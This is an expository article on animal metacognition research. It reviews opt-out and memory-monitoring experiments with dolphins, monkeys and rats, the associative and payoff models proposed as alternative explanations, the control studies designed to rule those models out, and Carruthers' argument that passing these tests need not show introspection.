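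Consider a monkey that judges whether boxes of pixels are dense or sparse. Answering earns a reward almost every time for boxes at the ends of the scale and about half the time for boxes near the boundary, while opting out always brings the same modest outcome. A monkey that has learned these reward rates and picks the most rewarding response will answer the easy boxes and skip the hard ones, just as a monkey that monitored its own uncertainty would. A bystander with a tally of past rewards could choose equally well for it. Forced trials do not rule out this explanation, although researchers had hoped they would. In 2008, Smith's group simulated an animal that only follows rewards and found that it was more accurate on trials it chose to take than on forced trials, an advantage that researchers had assumed required metacognition.

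### Three ways to pass without introspection

Hampton sorts the rival explanations into three classes and tries each one on the dolphin that could skip tones close to 2100 Hz.

The dolphin may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it heard a tone in the narrow band where answering often brought no reward. Hampton calls this an environmental cue association. The cue can be the test stimulus, a long delay before a memory test, or even a stray noise or an itch that distracts the animal. To test this explanation, an experimenter could ask the dolphin to tell 3100 Hz from tones between 2200 and 3099 Hz. A dolphin with a general sense of uncertainty should skip the hard tones in the new range at once, whereas one that had learned to avoid a particular band of pitch would have to learn again by trial and error.

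An animal's own behaviour can also be a cue. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, recall that the dolphin swam at the paddles so fast on easy trials that its bow wave sometimes soaked their electronics, but that it wavered on hard ones. An animal with no ready answer will waver whether or not it knows that it has none, so the wavering doesn't show that the dolphin knew it was unsure. Because wavering tends to come before mistakes, the dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle when it wavered, which Hampton calls a behavioural cue association. The cue is public, because anyone at the poolside could see it too. An animal that has to choose whether to take a test before seeing it can't use this cue, because the test cannot yet have made it waver.

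Response competition could explain the dolphin's choices even if it had learned nothing about difficulty. All three paddles were available together, and the dolphin could press only one. After an easy tone, it had a strong tendency to press the correct paddle, which outweighed its tendencies to press the others. After a hard tone, its tendencies to press left and right were both weak, so it was more likely to press the third paddle. Hampton compares this to a rat that explores a maze less when it knows where the food is, simply because it runs straight there. Having the animal choose before the test or bet after answering rules out this explanation.

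Hampton concludes that any of these mechanisms, or introspection, could have produced the dolphin's behaviour. He concludes the same about the monkeys that judged whether boxes were dense or sparse.

### A model with no self-knowledge

In 2008, Smith's group used simulations to quantify the objection, covering both its own experiments and other people's. One simulation imitated the rats that Foote and Crystal had trained to judge noises as short or long. In a 2009 article also titled *Metacognition in animals*, Crystal and Foote accepted that the model applied to their data.

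The model has a scale of 71 steps, from a 2-second noise to an 8-second noise. The simulated animal's impression, *x*, differs from the true step by a random error. These errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 18 steps.

In this model, which has no representation of confidence, each response has a strength for any impression, and the animal makes the strongest response. The strength of "short" is exp(−*k*(*x* − 1)), where *x* − 1 is the distance from the shortest noise and *k* sets how quickly strength falls with distance. The strength of "long" is exp(−*k*(71 − *x*)). Each answer is strongest at its own end of the scale because the extreme noises are the clearest examples and earn rewards most reliably. The model uses exponential curves because the psychologist Roger Shepard found that confusion between stimuli declines exponentially as they become less alike. Opting out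 has a constant strength, *t*, since it earns the same reward after every noise. On forced trials, the animal gives the stronger of the two answers.

A shorter scale makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose boxes range from step 1, the sparsest, to step 9, the densest, with the boundary at step 5. Let *k* be 0.5 and *t* be 0.2. "Sparse" then has a strength of exp(−0.5(*s* − 1)) at step *s*, and "dense" has a strength of exp(−0.5(9 − *s*)).

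| Step | "Sparse" | "Dense" | Opting out | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.2 | "Sparse" |
| 3 | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.2 | "Sparse" |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.082 | 0.2 | "Sparse" |
| 5 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.2 | Opts out |
| 6 | 0.082 | 0.223 | 0.2 | "Dense" |
| 7 | 0.050 | 0.368 | 0.2 | "Dense" |
| 9 | 0.018 | 1.000 | 0.2 | "Dense" |

The animal declines only the hard boxes in the middle, without monitoring anything. The number it declines depends on *t*. If *t* were 0.25, it would also decline boxes at steps 4 and 6, and if *t* were 0.1, it would decline none.

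The animal becomes more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones once it sometimes misperceives the boxes. Suppose that a box looks like its true step 40% of the time, like each step one away 20% of the time, and like each step two away 10% of the time. A box at step 4 is sparse. On 70% of trials it looks like step 2, 3 or 4, and the animal correctly answers "sparse". On 20% it looks like step 5, and the animal opts out if it can and guesses if it can't. On the remaining 10% it looks like step 6, and the animal wrongly answers "dense". The animal is right on 80% of forced trials, counting half of its guesses. When it may opt out, it takes 80 trials in every 100 and gets 70 of them right, or 87.5%.

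| True step | Declined | Accuracy on chosen trials | Accuracy on forced trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 100% | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 87.5% | 80% |

As the boxes get harder, the animal declines more of them and the accuracy gap widens. Researchers had treated these two patterns together as the standard for showing metacognition. The gap arises because the animal's impression of a box varies from trial to trial even when the box stays the same, and that impression tends to be more reliable at the ends of the scale than in the middle. A sparse box that looks very sparse is safe to answer, while one that looks middling is risky. The animal can use this difference without knowing that its perception makes errors. This explanation is first-order, meaning it uses only states about the world and no representation of the animal's own states.

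To compare this account with the metacognitive one, Smith's group also simulated an animal with a zone of uncertainty. It answered "short" up to step 23 and "long" from step 49, and declined everything in between. They then searched for the values of *k* and *t* that made the response-strength animal respond most like this one. With *k* at 0.098 and *t* at 0.110, the two animals' response rates differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points, about as much as two runs of the same simulation differed.

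The match is close because, with those values, opting out is the strongest response for impressions from step 24 to step 48, so both animals follow the same rule. They differ only in why they follow it, which results of this kind can't reveal.

The group's other associative model needs no reward for opting out. In the version for dense and sparse boxes, the strength of answering is exp(−*ke*), where *e* is the percentage of similar-looking boxes the animal has previously got wrong. Opting out is neutral and has a constant strength. With the best-fitting values, the animal opts out once *e* rises above about 23%. Its response rates differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points from those of an animal with a zone of uncertainty. Smith and colleagues concede that their dolphin may have responded this way. It mostly received timeouts for the hardest tones, while the third paddle brought a new,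 easy tone, so the dolphin may have been avoiding unpleasant tones.

### Payoffs and risk

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti reached a similar result with a behavioural economic model, in which an animal makes the response with the highest expected payoff, given what it perceives. They calculated the value of opting out from the rewards in the experiment, so they didn't have to assume a strength for that response.

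In their model of Foote and Crystal's experiment, a rat that hears a noise has an impression of its length, *x*. These impressions follow a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true length, with standard deviation σ. The model uses logarithms because animals tell durations apart by their ratio rather than their difference. *P*(*x*) is the probability that a noise that gave the impression *x* was short. Bayes' theorem gives this probability from how often the experimenter plays each noise and how likely each noise is to give that impression. A right answer earned six pellets and declining earned three, so the expected payoff of answering "short" is *P*(*x*) × 6^*c* and the payoff of declining is 3^*c*, where *c* describes the rat's attitude to risk.

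If *c* is 1, only the number of pellets matters and the rat has no reason to decline. If *c* is below 1, each extra pellet is worth less than the one before, and the rat prefers a certain reward to a gamble with the same average. The best fit to the rats' choices gave a *c* of 0.46. At that value, three pellets are worth 73% as much as six, so the simulated rat declines whenever its chance of being right is below 73%. It does this by learning what each response earns, on average, after similar noises, not by examining itself.

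The researchers first set σ at 0.38 to match the rats' accuracy on forced tests, then chose *c* to match how often the rats declined. Their simulated rat declined more often as the noises got harder, and it was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. But it declined the easiest noises less often than the real rats did, and it had an advantage on chosen tests at every duration, while the real rats had one only at the hardest. The researchers point out that the simulation therefore looks more metacognitive than the rats do.

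### Fading memories

Hampton's monkeys chose whether to take a memory test when nothing on the screen showed how hard it would be. Crystal and Foote argue that the response-strength model also applies here, with the fading of a memory replacing the scale of durations.

Suppose the strength of answering from memory is exp(−0.02*d*), where *d* is the delay in seconds. It is 0.37 after 50 seconds and 0.14 after 100 seconds, so an opt-out response with a constant strength of 0.2 becomes the stronger response after about 80 seconds. Memories will also differ in strength at the same delay, perhaps because the monkey looked at some images more carefully. The monkey will opt out when its memory is weak, and so will be more accurate on the tests it takes than on forced ones. When Hampton left out the sample image, the monkey's latest memory was from the previous trial and had had a long time to fade,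 so opting out would again be the stronger response.

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti had more trouble modeling memory tests. They treated a remembered stimulus as a value whose blur, σ, grows steadily with the delay. Their first simulated animal declined more often as the delay increased, but beyond a certain point it declined less often, unlike Hampton's monkeys. Declining earned the most reward only for values in a fixed region in the middle of the scale. As the memory blurred, more of its values fell outside this region, and the animal answered as though they were clear.

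To solve this, the researchers let the expected payoffs also depend on the length of the delay. After a long delay, even a memory that seems clear is unreliable, so declining the test has the higher expected payoff over a wider range of memory strengths. The new simulated animal declined more often after longer delays, and it was more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones. This change makes the model more complex, since the animal now has to learn different payoffs for different delays. Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with several delays in which to learn them. The researchers reply that both monkeys had already trained extensively with two delays and could have generalised from them. They add that when the delays varied, one monkey was no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, which suggests that it was using only the length of the delay.

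A bystander can observe a tone or a delay but not the strength of a memory, so the objection here is different. Crystal and Foote accept that the memory trace is internal but deny that this makes it metacognitive. They distinguish a primary representation, which is about a stimulus, from a secondary representation, which is about the primary one. A monkey that opts out because a trace is weak may be using only the trace itself, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the monkey also represents the trace as weak.

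Smith and colleagues think this stretches the idea of a stimulus too far. If any internal state can count as a stimulus, then a person's conscious doubt about their own memory is also just a response to a stimulus. They see responding to the dimness of a memory as profoundly different from avoiding an unpleasant tone. They also point to the same-different task, in which the monkeys had to respond to a relation between two boxes rather than to either box alone.

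### Why opting out is worth anything

Both sets of models require opting out to have some value for the animal. Hampton gave his monkeys food for opting out, and Foote and Crystal did the same with their rats, so the source of the value is obvious in those experiments. Other early experiments rewarded monkeys with a hint or a trial they were sure to win. Smith's group warned in 2008 that an animal might use a rewarded opt-out response for the sake of the reward alone. In the group's unpublished data, rats that earned nothing for opting out didn't use the response on the hard trials.

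Timeouts can make skipping a trial worthwhile even when skipping earns no food. Suppose a trial takes 5 seconds, a right answer earns one pellet, an error adds a 20-second timeout, and one trial in three is so hard that the animal can only guess between two answers. An animal that answers everything earns an average of 2.5 pellets every three trials, which take 25 seconds including the expected timeout, so it gets 6 pellets a minute. An animal that skips the hard trials earns only 2 pellets every three trials, but these take 15 seconds, so it gets 8 pellets a minute.

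Crystal and Foote ran a simulation of this kind using the payoffs from an experiment in which monkeys got no food for opting out. They varied the strength of the opt-out response from 0 to 1, and food per minute peaked at an intermediate strength. A monkey could therefore learn a useful level of opting out from how quickly food arrived. Crystal and Foote also suspect that these monkeys had a habit from earlier experiments, where they had earned food for pushing the joystick in the direction now used to opt out.

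Smith's group recommended opt-out responses that earn nothing, but Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, think that rewarding the opt-out doesn't spoil the test, because even a fully metacognitive subject needs some reason to choose it. They imagine a quiz host who asks which of two football clubs won a championship and offers $1,000 for the right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a pass. A contestant who knows they have no idea should still guess. For these critics, the important question is what information the animal uses to choose.

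### Morgan's canon and the simplest explanation

When two explanations fit the data equally well, many comparative psychologists apply Morgan's canon, a rule from the nineteenth-century British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan. It forbids explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would do. Morgan's terrier Tony could open a garden gate, which a visitor might have taken for insight, but Morgan had watched the dog learn to do it gradually through many failed attempts. Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018) explain in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits* that the canon was a reaction against Charles Darwin and George Romanes, who had used anecdotes to argue that human and animal minds differ only in degree.

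Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Morgan's canon "has seldom had a fatter target to shoot at than animal metacognition". Crystal and Foote apply it strictly. They say that if a model with only primary representations produces the observed data, researchers shouldn't choose a metacognitive explanation without separate evidence for it.

The canon itself is disputed. More than 70% of the animal-cognition researchers who answered a survey for *The hidden side of animal cognition research* agreed that it was important, though many who added comments called it ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly. Mercado (2016) reports in *Interpretations without justification* that several philosophers have argued that it is not a legitimate basis for choosing between explanations, and that one of them would replace it with the general principles that all sciences share. The explanation that relies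 on "lower" processes also may not be the simpler one. An animal that learns a separate set of payoffs for every delay uses only basic learning, but it isn't obvious that this is simpler than checking whether it remembers.

Showing that an associative model fits the animals' responses does little to settle whether they learned by association, because the same mathematics can describe people, including those who said they skipped because they were in doubt. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti suggest that human metacognition may also be ordinary learning. Researchers at SUNY Buffalo and Georgia State University draw the opposite lesson in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, objecting to the use of a mathematical model as proof of one explanation of an animal's behaviour.

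Defenders of metacognition can also reply that the simplest account of one result may not be the simplest account of them all. Hampton judged how well his three mechanisms could explain seven sets of experiments:

| Experiment | Environmental cues | Animal's own behaviour | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Monkeys, dense or sparse boxes | Possible | Possible | Possible |
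| Monkeys, items in a list | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Apes and monkeys, tubes | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |
| Rats, length of a noise | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys, bets after answering | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Monkeys, choice before a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |

None of the three mechanisms explains every experiment, so a critic who relies on them has to switch explanations from one experiment to the next. Hampton thought introspection was possible in all seven experiments and the most likely explanation in the last, but he held this conclusion tentatively because he had considered only some of the alternatives. The objection about switching explanations is weaker against the response-strength model, because Crystal and Foote apply it to both perception and memory.

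Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti admit that their model may not explain how monkeys carried their betting over from a perceptual task to a memory task. They argue that this would not be evidence of metacognition, since another simple model might explain it. They want a working model of metacognition that fits the data better than its rivals, and in 2009 they knew of none.

Crystal and Foote would accept less evidence of metacognition. If simple models could explain five tasks but two new ones required metacognition, they would reinterpret all seven as metacognitive, because a single explanation would be more economical. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that researchers now agree that simple associative learning can't fully explain what primates do in these tests. It adds that people may also rely on external cues to judge their own knowledge, so an animal that uses such cues may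 still have metacognition.

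## Which experiments separate association from monitoring?

Associative learning needs both a recognisable cue and feedback. From about 2006, researchers designed experiments that interfered with one or the other. Some held back the feedback, some moved the animal to a new task, and some weakened its memory without changing anything it could see. Most used rhesus monkeys, and few used more than eight animals.

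### Holding back the feedback

In most opt-out experiments, a monkey finds out at once whether its answer was right. In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (Smith, Redford and colleagues, 2006), two monkeys judged boxes of pixels as sparse or dense and could decline any trial, but they got no feedback until the end of a block of trials. The computer then delivered all the food for right answers, followed by all the timeouts for errors, so the monkeys couldn't tell which answer had earned which result.

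One of the two still declined difficult trials, and he kept doing so when the experimenters moved him to new ranges of density. In those ranges he got only delayed feedback on difficult boxes, though he briefly got immediate feedback on the easiest boxes as he entered each new range.

He declined boxes in two density bands equally often, although when he answered he was right on 95% of the boxes in one band and only 24% in the other. An animal avoiding stimuli with a bad record would have declined the second band far more often. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so he must have been misclassifying most boxes in the second band. His dividing line between sparse and dense evidently differed from the experimenters'. Smith and colleagues argue that his opt-outs depended on how he had organised the decision, not on the rewards.

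Delaying the feedback weakens the link between a box and its outcome without removing it. Suppose the monkey answers all four trials in a block and averages 75% correct on three of them. If the remaining box comes from the 95% band, about 80% of his answers will earn food on average. If it comes from the 24% band, about 62% will. An animal that credited every box with the average result of its block would therefore find an 18-point difference between the two bands, compared with 71 points under immediate feedback. It could eventually learn from that difference, but this monkey's equal opt-out rates suggest that he hadn't.

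Justin Couchman and colleagues extended the method in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010). People and monkeys did a series of different kinds of opt-out tasks, so what they learned about the stimuli in one task was little help in the next. Feedback again came late and out of order. Both species still mostly declined the hardest trials.

In 2012 the psychologist Mike Le Pelley published a simulation that reproduced the main results of this experiment. His simulated animal was a simple reinforcement learner, which strengthens a response after a reward and weakens it after a penalty, and it did no monitoring. Such a learner can generalize from the easy trials, on which the monkeys had received immediate feedback. An animal that has earned food for calling very sparse boxes "sparse" will tend to give the same answer, a little less strongly, to slightly denser boxes. The same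 happens with "dense" answers at the other end. Both tendencies are weakest for boxes of middling density, so an opt-out response that has kept some strength from earlier tasks can be the strongest response there, even if the animal has never had immediate feedback on such a box.

This kind of generalisation would also explain the monkey's behaviour in the 2006 experiment. An animal that generalises from the two ends opts out where it is about equally likely to answer "sparse" or "dense", which can be some way from the true boundary. If it leans towards "dense", this point shifts towards the sparse end. The animal then declines boxes on either side of the new point, including some that it usually gets right and some that it usually gets wrong. The monkey's equal opt-out rates are therefore good evidence that it wasn't keeping a tally of outcomes for each density, but they do little to rule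 out generalisation.

Smith, Couchman and Beran replied in 2014 that associative models still failed to explain important findings, and that the focus on abstract mathematical models created problems of interpretation. Deferred feedback alone seems unlikely to settle the dispute, because a monkey needs some feedback to learn that one response means "sparse" and the other "dense", and what it learns can spread to boxes of intermediate density.

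### Moving the response to a new task

In a transfer test, the experimenter gives a new task to an animal that has learned to opt out of trials in another, and checks whether it immediately opts out of the right ones. Hampton proposed testing the dolphin this way with a new range of tones.

In 2006 David Washburn, Smith and Wendy Shields reported that four rhesus monkeys had done this with two tasks they already knew. In one task, a monkey has to learn by trial and error which of two objects brings food, so it can't know the answer the first time it sees a pair. The monkeys used the uncertain response significantly less on trials where they might have known the answer. However, an observer could also have identified these trials by whether the pair of objects was new.

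This sort of cue is easier to avoid in memory tests. In *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)*, Templer (2009) had six monkeys remember which of four locations they had been shown. The four locations were the same on every trial, so their appearance could not indicate which tests would be hard. Templer and Hampton reported in 2012 that monkeys made adaptive choices across several generalisation tests of this kind.

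The most detailed transfer study, *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks* (Brown, 2015; published as an article by Brown, Templer and Hampton in 2017), put both kinds of task in a single series. It started with 12 monkeys, six of which had taken part in Templer's experiments. The monkeys first learned to pick out a target circle from three circles of a different size. On the hardest trials, all four circles were identical, and the computer had chosen one of them as the "target". A right answer earned two food pellets, a wrong one led to a timeout, and declining to answer earned one pellet.

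Eight of the monkeys learned to decline the hardest trials at least 30 percentage points more often than the easiest. This took at least 20 sessions of 180 trials. For some monkeys, the experimenters lengthened the timeouts, to as long as four minutes. The other four monkeys never learned to do this and left the study.

The remaining monkeys then did five new tasks, one after another. In the first three, they had to find a target by its brightness, the length of an arc, or the rotation of a pattern of dots. The last two were memory tests in which they had to find a picture seen up to 48 seconds earlier. In the first memory test, the decline option appeared alongside the test pictures. In the second, the monkeys had to choose whether to decline before they saw the test pictures. For each task, Brown analysed only the first session in which the monkeys could decline.

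The table shows p-values, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| New task | Monkeys | Hardest trials declined more often than easiest | More accurate on chosen trials than on forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Arc length | 7 | below 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Rotation | 7 | below 0.05 | below 0.05 |
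| Memory, choice alongside the test | 7 | below 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Memory, choice before the test | 6 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The monkeys as a group failed the first transfer. They declined 69% of the brightness trials on which they had the option, compared with 40% in the size task, and two monkeys declined every brightness trial they could. By the third new task, the group used the opt-out response appropriately from the first session. Performance worsened again when the monkeys had to choose before the memory test whether to opt out, although their opt-outs still varied significantly with the length of the delay.

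This slow improvement is hard to explain if the monkeys had been monitoring a general feeling of uncertainty all along, since they could have used that feeling in the brightness task too. Brown suggests that seeing the decline button in an unfamiliar setting may have surprised the monkeys at first, and that they may also have needed practice with it in several tasks. Another possibility is that they began with an obvious cue, such as the look of a particular display, and came to rely on a private one when the obvious cues kept changing.

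A monkey that has only learned how much food each response brings could also show immediate transfer. Before each test, the monkeys practised the new discrimination without the decline option and received food or a timeout after every answer, so they could learn the average reward for answering. This was about 1.7 pellets a trial on the easiest displays, where they had to reach 85% accuracy before moving on, and half a pellet on the hardest, where they had to guess among four identical stimuli. Declining had always earned one pellet. A monkey that remembered these values would know when to decline the first time the button appeared, without making any judgment about itself.

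The accuracy figures from the original size task suggest something similar. At each level of difficulty, the monkeys were about as accurate on trials they had chosen as on forced ones. Their overall accuracy was higher on chosen trials only because they declined more of the difficult displays. An observer who could see the circle sizes could have made the same choices for them.

The memory tests remove the display as a cue, because the same four pictures appeared every time. But the length of the wait is still a possible cue. The monkeys had sat through many waits of 0.2 to 48 seconds in training, so a monkey could have learned that long waits usually lead to failure. Brown's series does rule out the simplest associative account, in which the animal links the decline button to a specific set of tones, circles or boxes.

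Rats have also passed a transfer test. In 2017 Victoria Templer, Keith Lee and Aidan Preston gave rats memory tests for odours and let them decline a test in exchange for a smaller, guaranteed reward. The rats kept using this option appropriately across different versions of the test. Every version used odours, so this transfer is narrower than the one from circle sizes to remembered pictures.

### Weakening a memory directly

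Anyone watching Hampton's no-sample trials could see that the picture was missing. *With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain* (Washburn and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by using transcranial magnetic stimulation on the monkey's brain. A coil held against the head produces a magnetic pulse that briefly disrupts activity in the brain tissue underneath.

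The monkey had to remember images that appeared on one side of the screen. Each hemisphere of the brain first processes images from the opposite side, so the experimenters could disrupt the hemisphere that had first processed the image. *With his memory magnetically erased, a monkey knows he is uncertain* reports that after this disruption, the monkey recognised fewer images and used the uncertain response significantly more often than in the control conditions.

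The images on the screen gave the monkey no clue that these trials would be harder. Neither an association between particular images and failure nor the length of the delay can explain the extra opt-outs. But a magnetic pulse makes a click and can be felt on the scalp, so the argument depends on how well the control conditions matched these sensations. The experiment also tested only one monkey. And an animal whose tendency to answer weakens along with its memory, as in the response-strength model, would also have opted out more.

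The monkey might also have noticed its own hesitation. The stimulation could have slowed its answers, and the monkey could already have learned that slow answers are often wrong. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* examines this possibility in a different task. Six monkeys saw five pictures in a row, drawn from a pool of 6,000, then saw two of the five again and chose the one that had come first. When more pictures had come between the two, the monkeys did better and declined fewer tests. Nothing in the test display showed how far apart the two pictures had been.

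The monkeys took 1,565 milliseconds on average to decline and 1,367 to accept. If this delay were the cue for declining, it should have been longer for pairs that had been close together, which the monkeys declined more often. The researchers found no reliable relationship between response time and the number of pictures in between, and concluded that hesitation could not be controlling the choice. With six monkeys, they could have missed a small effect. They also designed the test so that the pictures did not respond to touch until the monkey had accepted the test, which made it unlikely that the monkey declined just because it had no answer ready.

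The brain-stimulation study *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance* (2022) gives better evidence about hesitation. Monkeys showed their confidence by how long they were willing to wait for a reward after answering. Normally, their waiting time was unrelated to how quickly they had answered. When the researchers disrupted area 46d, at the front of the brain, the two became related, as if the monkeys had begun to judge their answers by their own speed. They still waited longer after right answers than after wrong ones, though their waiting times distinguished the two less well. So monkeys can use their own hesitation as a cue, but these monkeys seem to have done so only when some better source of information was disrupted.

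### "Uncertain" and "middle"

In a task with sparse and dense boxes, a monkey might treat medium-density boxes as a third category and learn to give them the decline response, just as it learns the other two responses for sparse and dense ones. If so, the decline response should be as easy to learn as a response that is openly rewarded for identifying medium-density boxes, and the same factors should affect both.

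Beran, Smith and colleagues compared two tasks in 2009 with six capuchins. In one, the monkeys could use an uncertainty response to skip difficult boxes near the middle of the range. In the other, they earned a reward for giving a "middle" response to the same boxes. The capuchins learned to use the middle response but hardly ever used the uncertainty response. In a second experiment, the researchers matched the pace and rewards of the two tasks. Five of the six monkeys behaved as before, and the sixth used both responses appropriately.

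The boxes were the same in both tasks, so if both responses were simply learned reactions to medium density, the capuchins should have found them equally easy. This doesn't show that macaques, which do use the uncertainty response, are monitoring themselves, because capuchins may just be more willing to gamble when a guess between two answers is right half the time. Beran and colleagues later tested this by giving the monkeys memory tests with six options, so that a guess would usually fail, and the difference between capuchins and rhesus monkeys narrowed. Some of the capuchins' reluctance to use the uncertainty response may therefore have come from a greater willingness to take risks.

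*Executive attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques* (2013), by Smith and colleagues, tested only macaques. Four monkeys classified boxes as sparse or dense. They also had a third response, either an uncertainty response for declining difficult trials or a middle response for identifying boxes of medium density. The experimenters sometimes added a memory task that the monkeys had to do while judging the boxes.

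The extra task disrupted the uncertainty response far more than the sparse, middle or dense responses. Similarly, a person can often carry out a practised routine while remembering a phone number, but finds it harder to make a careful decision. The researchers concluded that the monkeys' choice to decline is a higher-level decision that depends on attention and working memory (the small amount of information a mind can keep active at once). Hampton (2019) likewise describes monkeys' metacognition as sometimes effortful, because a competing task degrades it.

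This experiment is hard to reconcile with the basic response-strength model, in which opting out has a constant strength and is the least demanding response. A critic could add an assumption, for instance that distraction weakens whichever response the monkey has practised least or finds least rewarding. But that assumption would also have to explain why the memory task had much less effect on the middle response, which applies to the same hard-to-classify region of the scale as the uncertainty response. Even so, a decision that uses working memory could still be a decision about the boxes. The effect of the memory load shows that the monkeys were doing more than reacting to medium density, but not that they were thinking about their own knowledge.

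### Seven explanations for one behaviour

Each of the experiments so far addressed one or two alternative explanations. In 2015 Benjamin Basile, Hampton and colleagues tested seven explanations together for why monkeys in the tubes task look inside more often when they haven't seen the baiting.

| Hypothesis | Why a monkey would look before it chooses |
|---|---|
| Memory monitoring | It checks its memory and finds that it doesn't know |
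| Behavioural cue association | It has learned that looking pays off when it finds itself hesitating |
| Rote response learning | It has memorised which kinds of trial call for a look |
| Expectancy violation | It expected to see the food go in, and is surprised that it didn't |
| Response competition | No tube attracts its hand strongly enough to stop it from looking |
| Generalised search | It always looks around until it finds food |
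| Postural mediation | It hasn't seen the food, so its body isn't already turned towards the right tube |

The researchers turned the problem into a computer task in which a monkey could take a memory test immediately or first see the answer again. The monkeys tended to choose to see the answer again when their memory was poor, whether the experimenters had weakened it or it happened to be weak on that trial.

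The second result is more important. When the experimenter makes a test harder, the change itself may provide a cue, but natural variation in memory strength involves no such change. A monkey that had memorised which kinds of trial call for a second look would have had no cue to follow.

Basile's group found no evidence for six of the seven hypotheses and repeated evidence for memory monitoring. They also found limited evidence that the monkeys were sensitive to how easily a memory came to mind, as distinct from how strong it was. Finding no evidence for an explanation doesn't disprove it, but several different tests gave consistent results. The seven hypotheses did not include the response-strength model, which also predicts that a monkey that remembers the answer poorly will ask to see it.

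### What the controls rule out

Together, these experiments rule out explanations that rely on cues an observer could see. Monkeys opt out of tests that look identical, so avoiding certain stimuli can't be the whole explanation. Whether they ask to see an answer again depends on chance variation in their memory, which a habit tied to trial type can't explain. Monkeys appear to use hesitation as a cue only in special circumstances. A critic could still find a public cue to explain any one of these results but, as with Hampton's three mechanisms, no single cue explains them all.

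Some of the most telling results come from one animal each, including the finding that a monkey coped with delayed feedback and the experiment that disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses. The larger studies drew partly on the same monkeys, which had spent years on computer tests. The results show what some highly trained rhesus monkeys can do, but they are weaker evidence about monkeys in general.

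Association could also still explain the result if a weak memory is itself a cue and reward has taught the monkey to decline when that cue is present. Smith and colleagues object to counting every internal state as a stimulus. They imagine an animal that reports uncertainty about whether a proof of God's existence is circular, which nobody would call a response to a stimulus. They care about how sophisticated the uncertain judgment is, and they accept that researchers may reasonably differ on whether doubt about a memory is sophisticated enough.

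In a commentary on the exchange between Smith's group and its critics, Basile and Hampton (2014) instead treat metacognition as a kind of discrimination, in which an animal learns to respond to a cue as it does in any other task. Learning by association then doesn't rule out monitoring, because an animal could learn by association to use its own memory strength as a cue. People may acquire some of their self-knowledge in the same way. A student who has often failed questions when nothing came to mind learns to skip such questions, and she still consults her memory to decide which ones to skip.

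On this view, the cue an animal learned to use matters more than whether it learned to opt out. An animal that uses the strength of its memory has information that an observer lacks, even though it learned from rewards how useful that information is.

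## Does passing these tests show introspection?

An animal could use the strength of its memory, as Basile and Hampton suggest, without thinking about its memory. A driver may slow down in fog because she can't see well while thinking only about the road. Likewise, a monkey might decline a test because its memory is weak without representing the memory as weak or itself as unsure. Controls against associative learning don't answer this objection because they address how the monkey learned to respond, not what it is thinking about.

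The philosopher Peter Carruthers has developed the objection at length. He accepts the case against simple association and agrees that monkeys make flexible, deliberate decisions, but denies that these decisions are metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams (2019) point out in *Comparative Metacognition* that in human psychology, a metacognitive process is about another mental process as well as controlling it. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not called metacognitive. On their definition, metacognition must represent the animal's own mental state, however vaguely.

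### Decisions about risk

In 2008 Carruthers argued that beliefs and desires of different strengths are enough to explain opting out. Suppose a monkey believes, with a strength of 55%, that a box of pixels is dense. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer leads to a timeout worth −1, and skipping to the next trial is worth 0.2. Answering "dense" is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, so the monkey skips. At a strength of 90%, answering would be worth 0.80, so the monkey would answer. The monkey's choice depends on the strength of its belief, but it doesn't need a belief about that strength.

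Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti used similar arithmetic, but their simulated animal had to learn the value of each response from past rewards. Carruthers accepts that animals can look ahead, as people do. In his later work with Brendan Ritchie and with David Williams, a monkey imagines pressing "dense", expects to fail and feels bad about pressing it, so skipping seems better. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers notes that imagining actions this way uses working memory, which would explain why an extra memory task disrupted the macaques' uncertainty responses.

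Carruthers and Ritchie also suggested in 2012 that capuchins rarely opted out because they were less sensitive to risk than macaques, not because they were less self-aware. Beran's later tests with six options supported this.

Carruthers argues that animals can pass memory tests without monitoring their memory. Hampton's monkeys could have followed the rule "take the test only if that picture was on the screen". A monkey that can bring a picture to mind expects to succeed and takes the test, while one that can't has no reason to expect success and prefers the guaranteed food. The monkey needs a memory to do this, but it doesn't need to notice that it has one. The chimpanzees that walked to the food dispenser after right answers may similarly have been thinking "that picture was there before", which is a thought about the picture rather than about their own memory.

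Carruthers and Williams use curiosity to explain why animals look into tubes. In their account, curiosity is a feeling directed at a question about the world, such as where the food is, and not a wish to know something. When an animal searches its memory for the food and finds nothing, the question arises and moves it to look. Pigeons will give up part of a reward to learn a few seconds earlier whether it is coming. Ten-month-old infants who have seen an object apparently pass through a wall will bang it on a surface. Carruthers and Williams expect few researchers to credit pigeons or infants with metacognition on this evidence.

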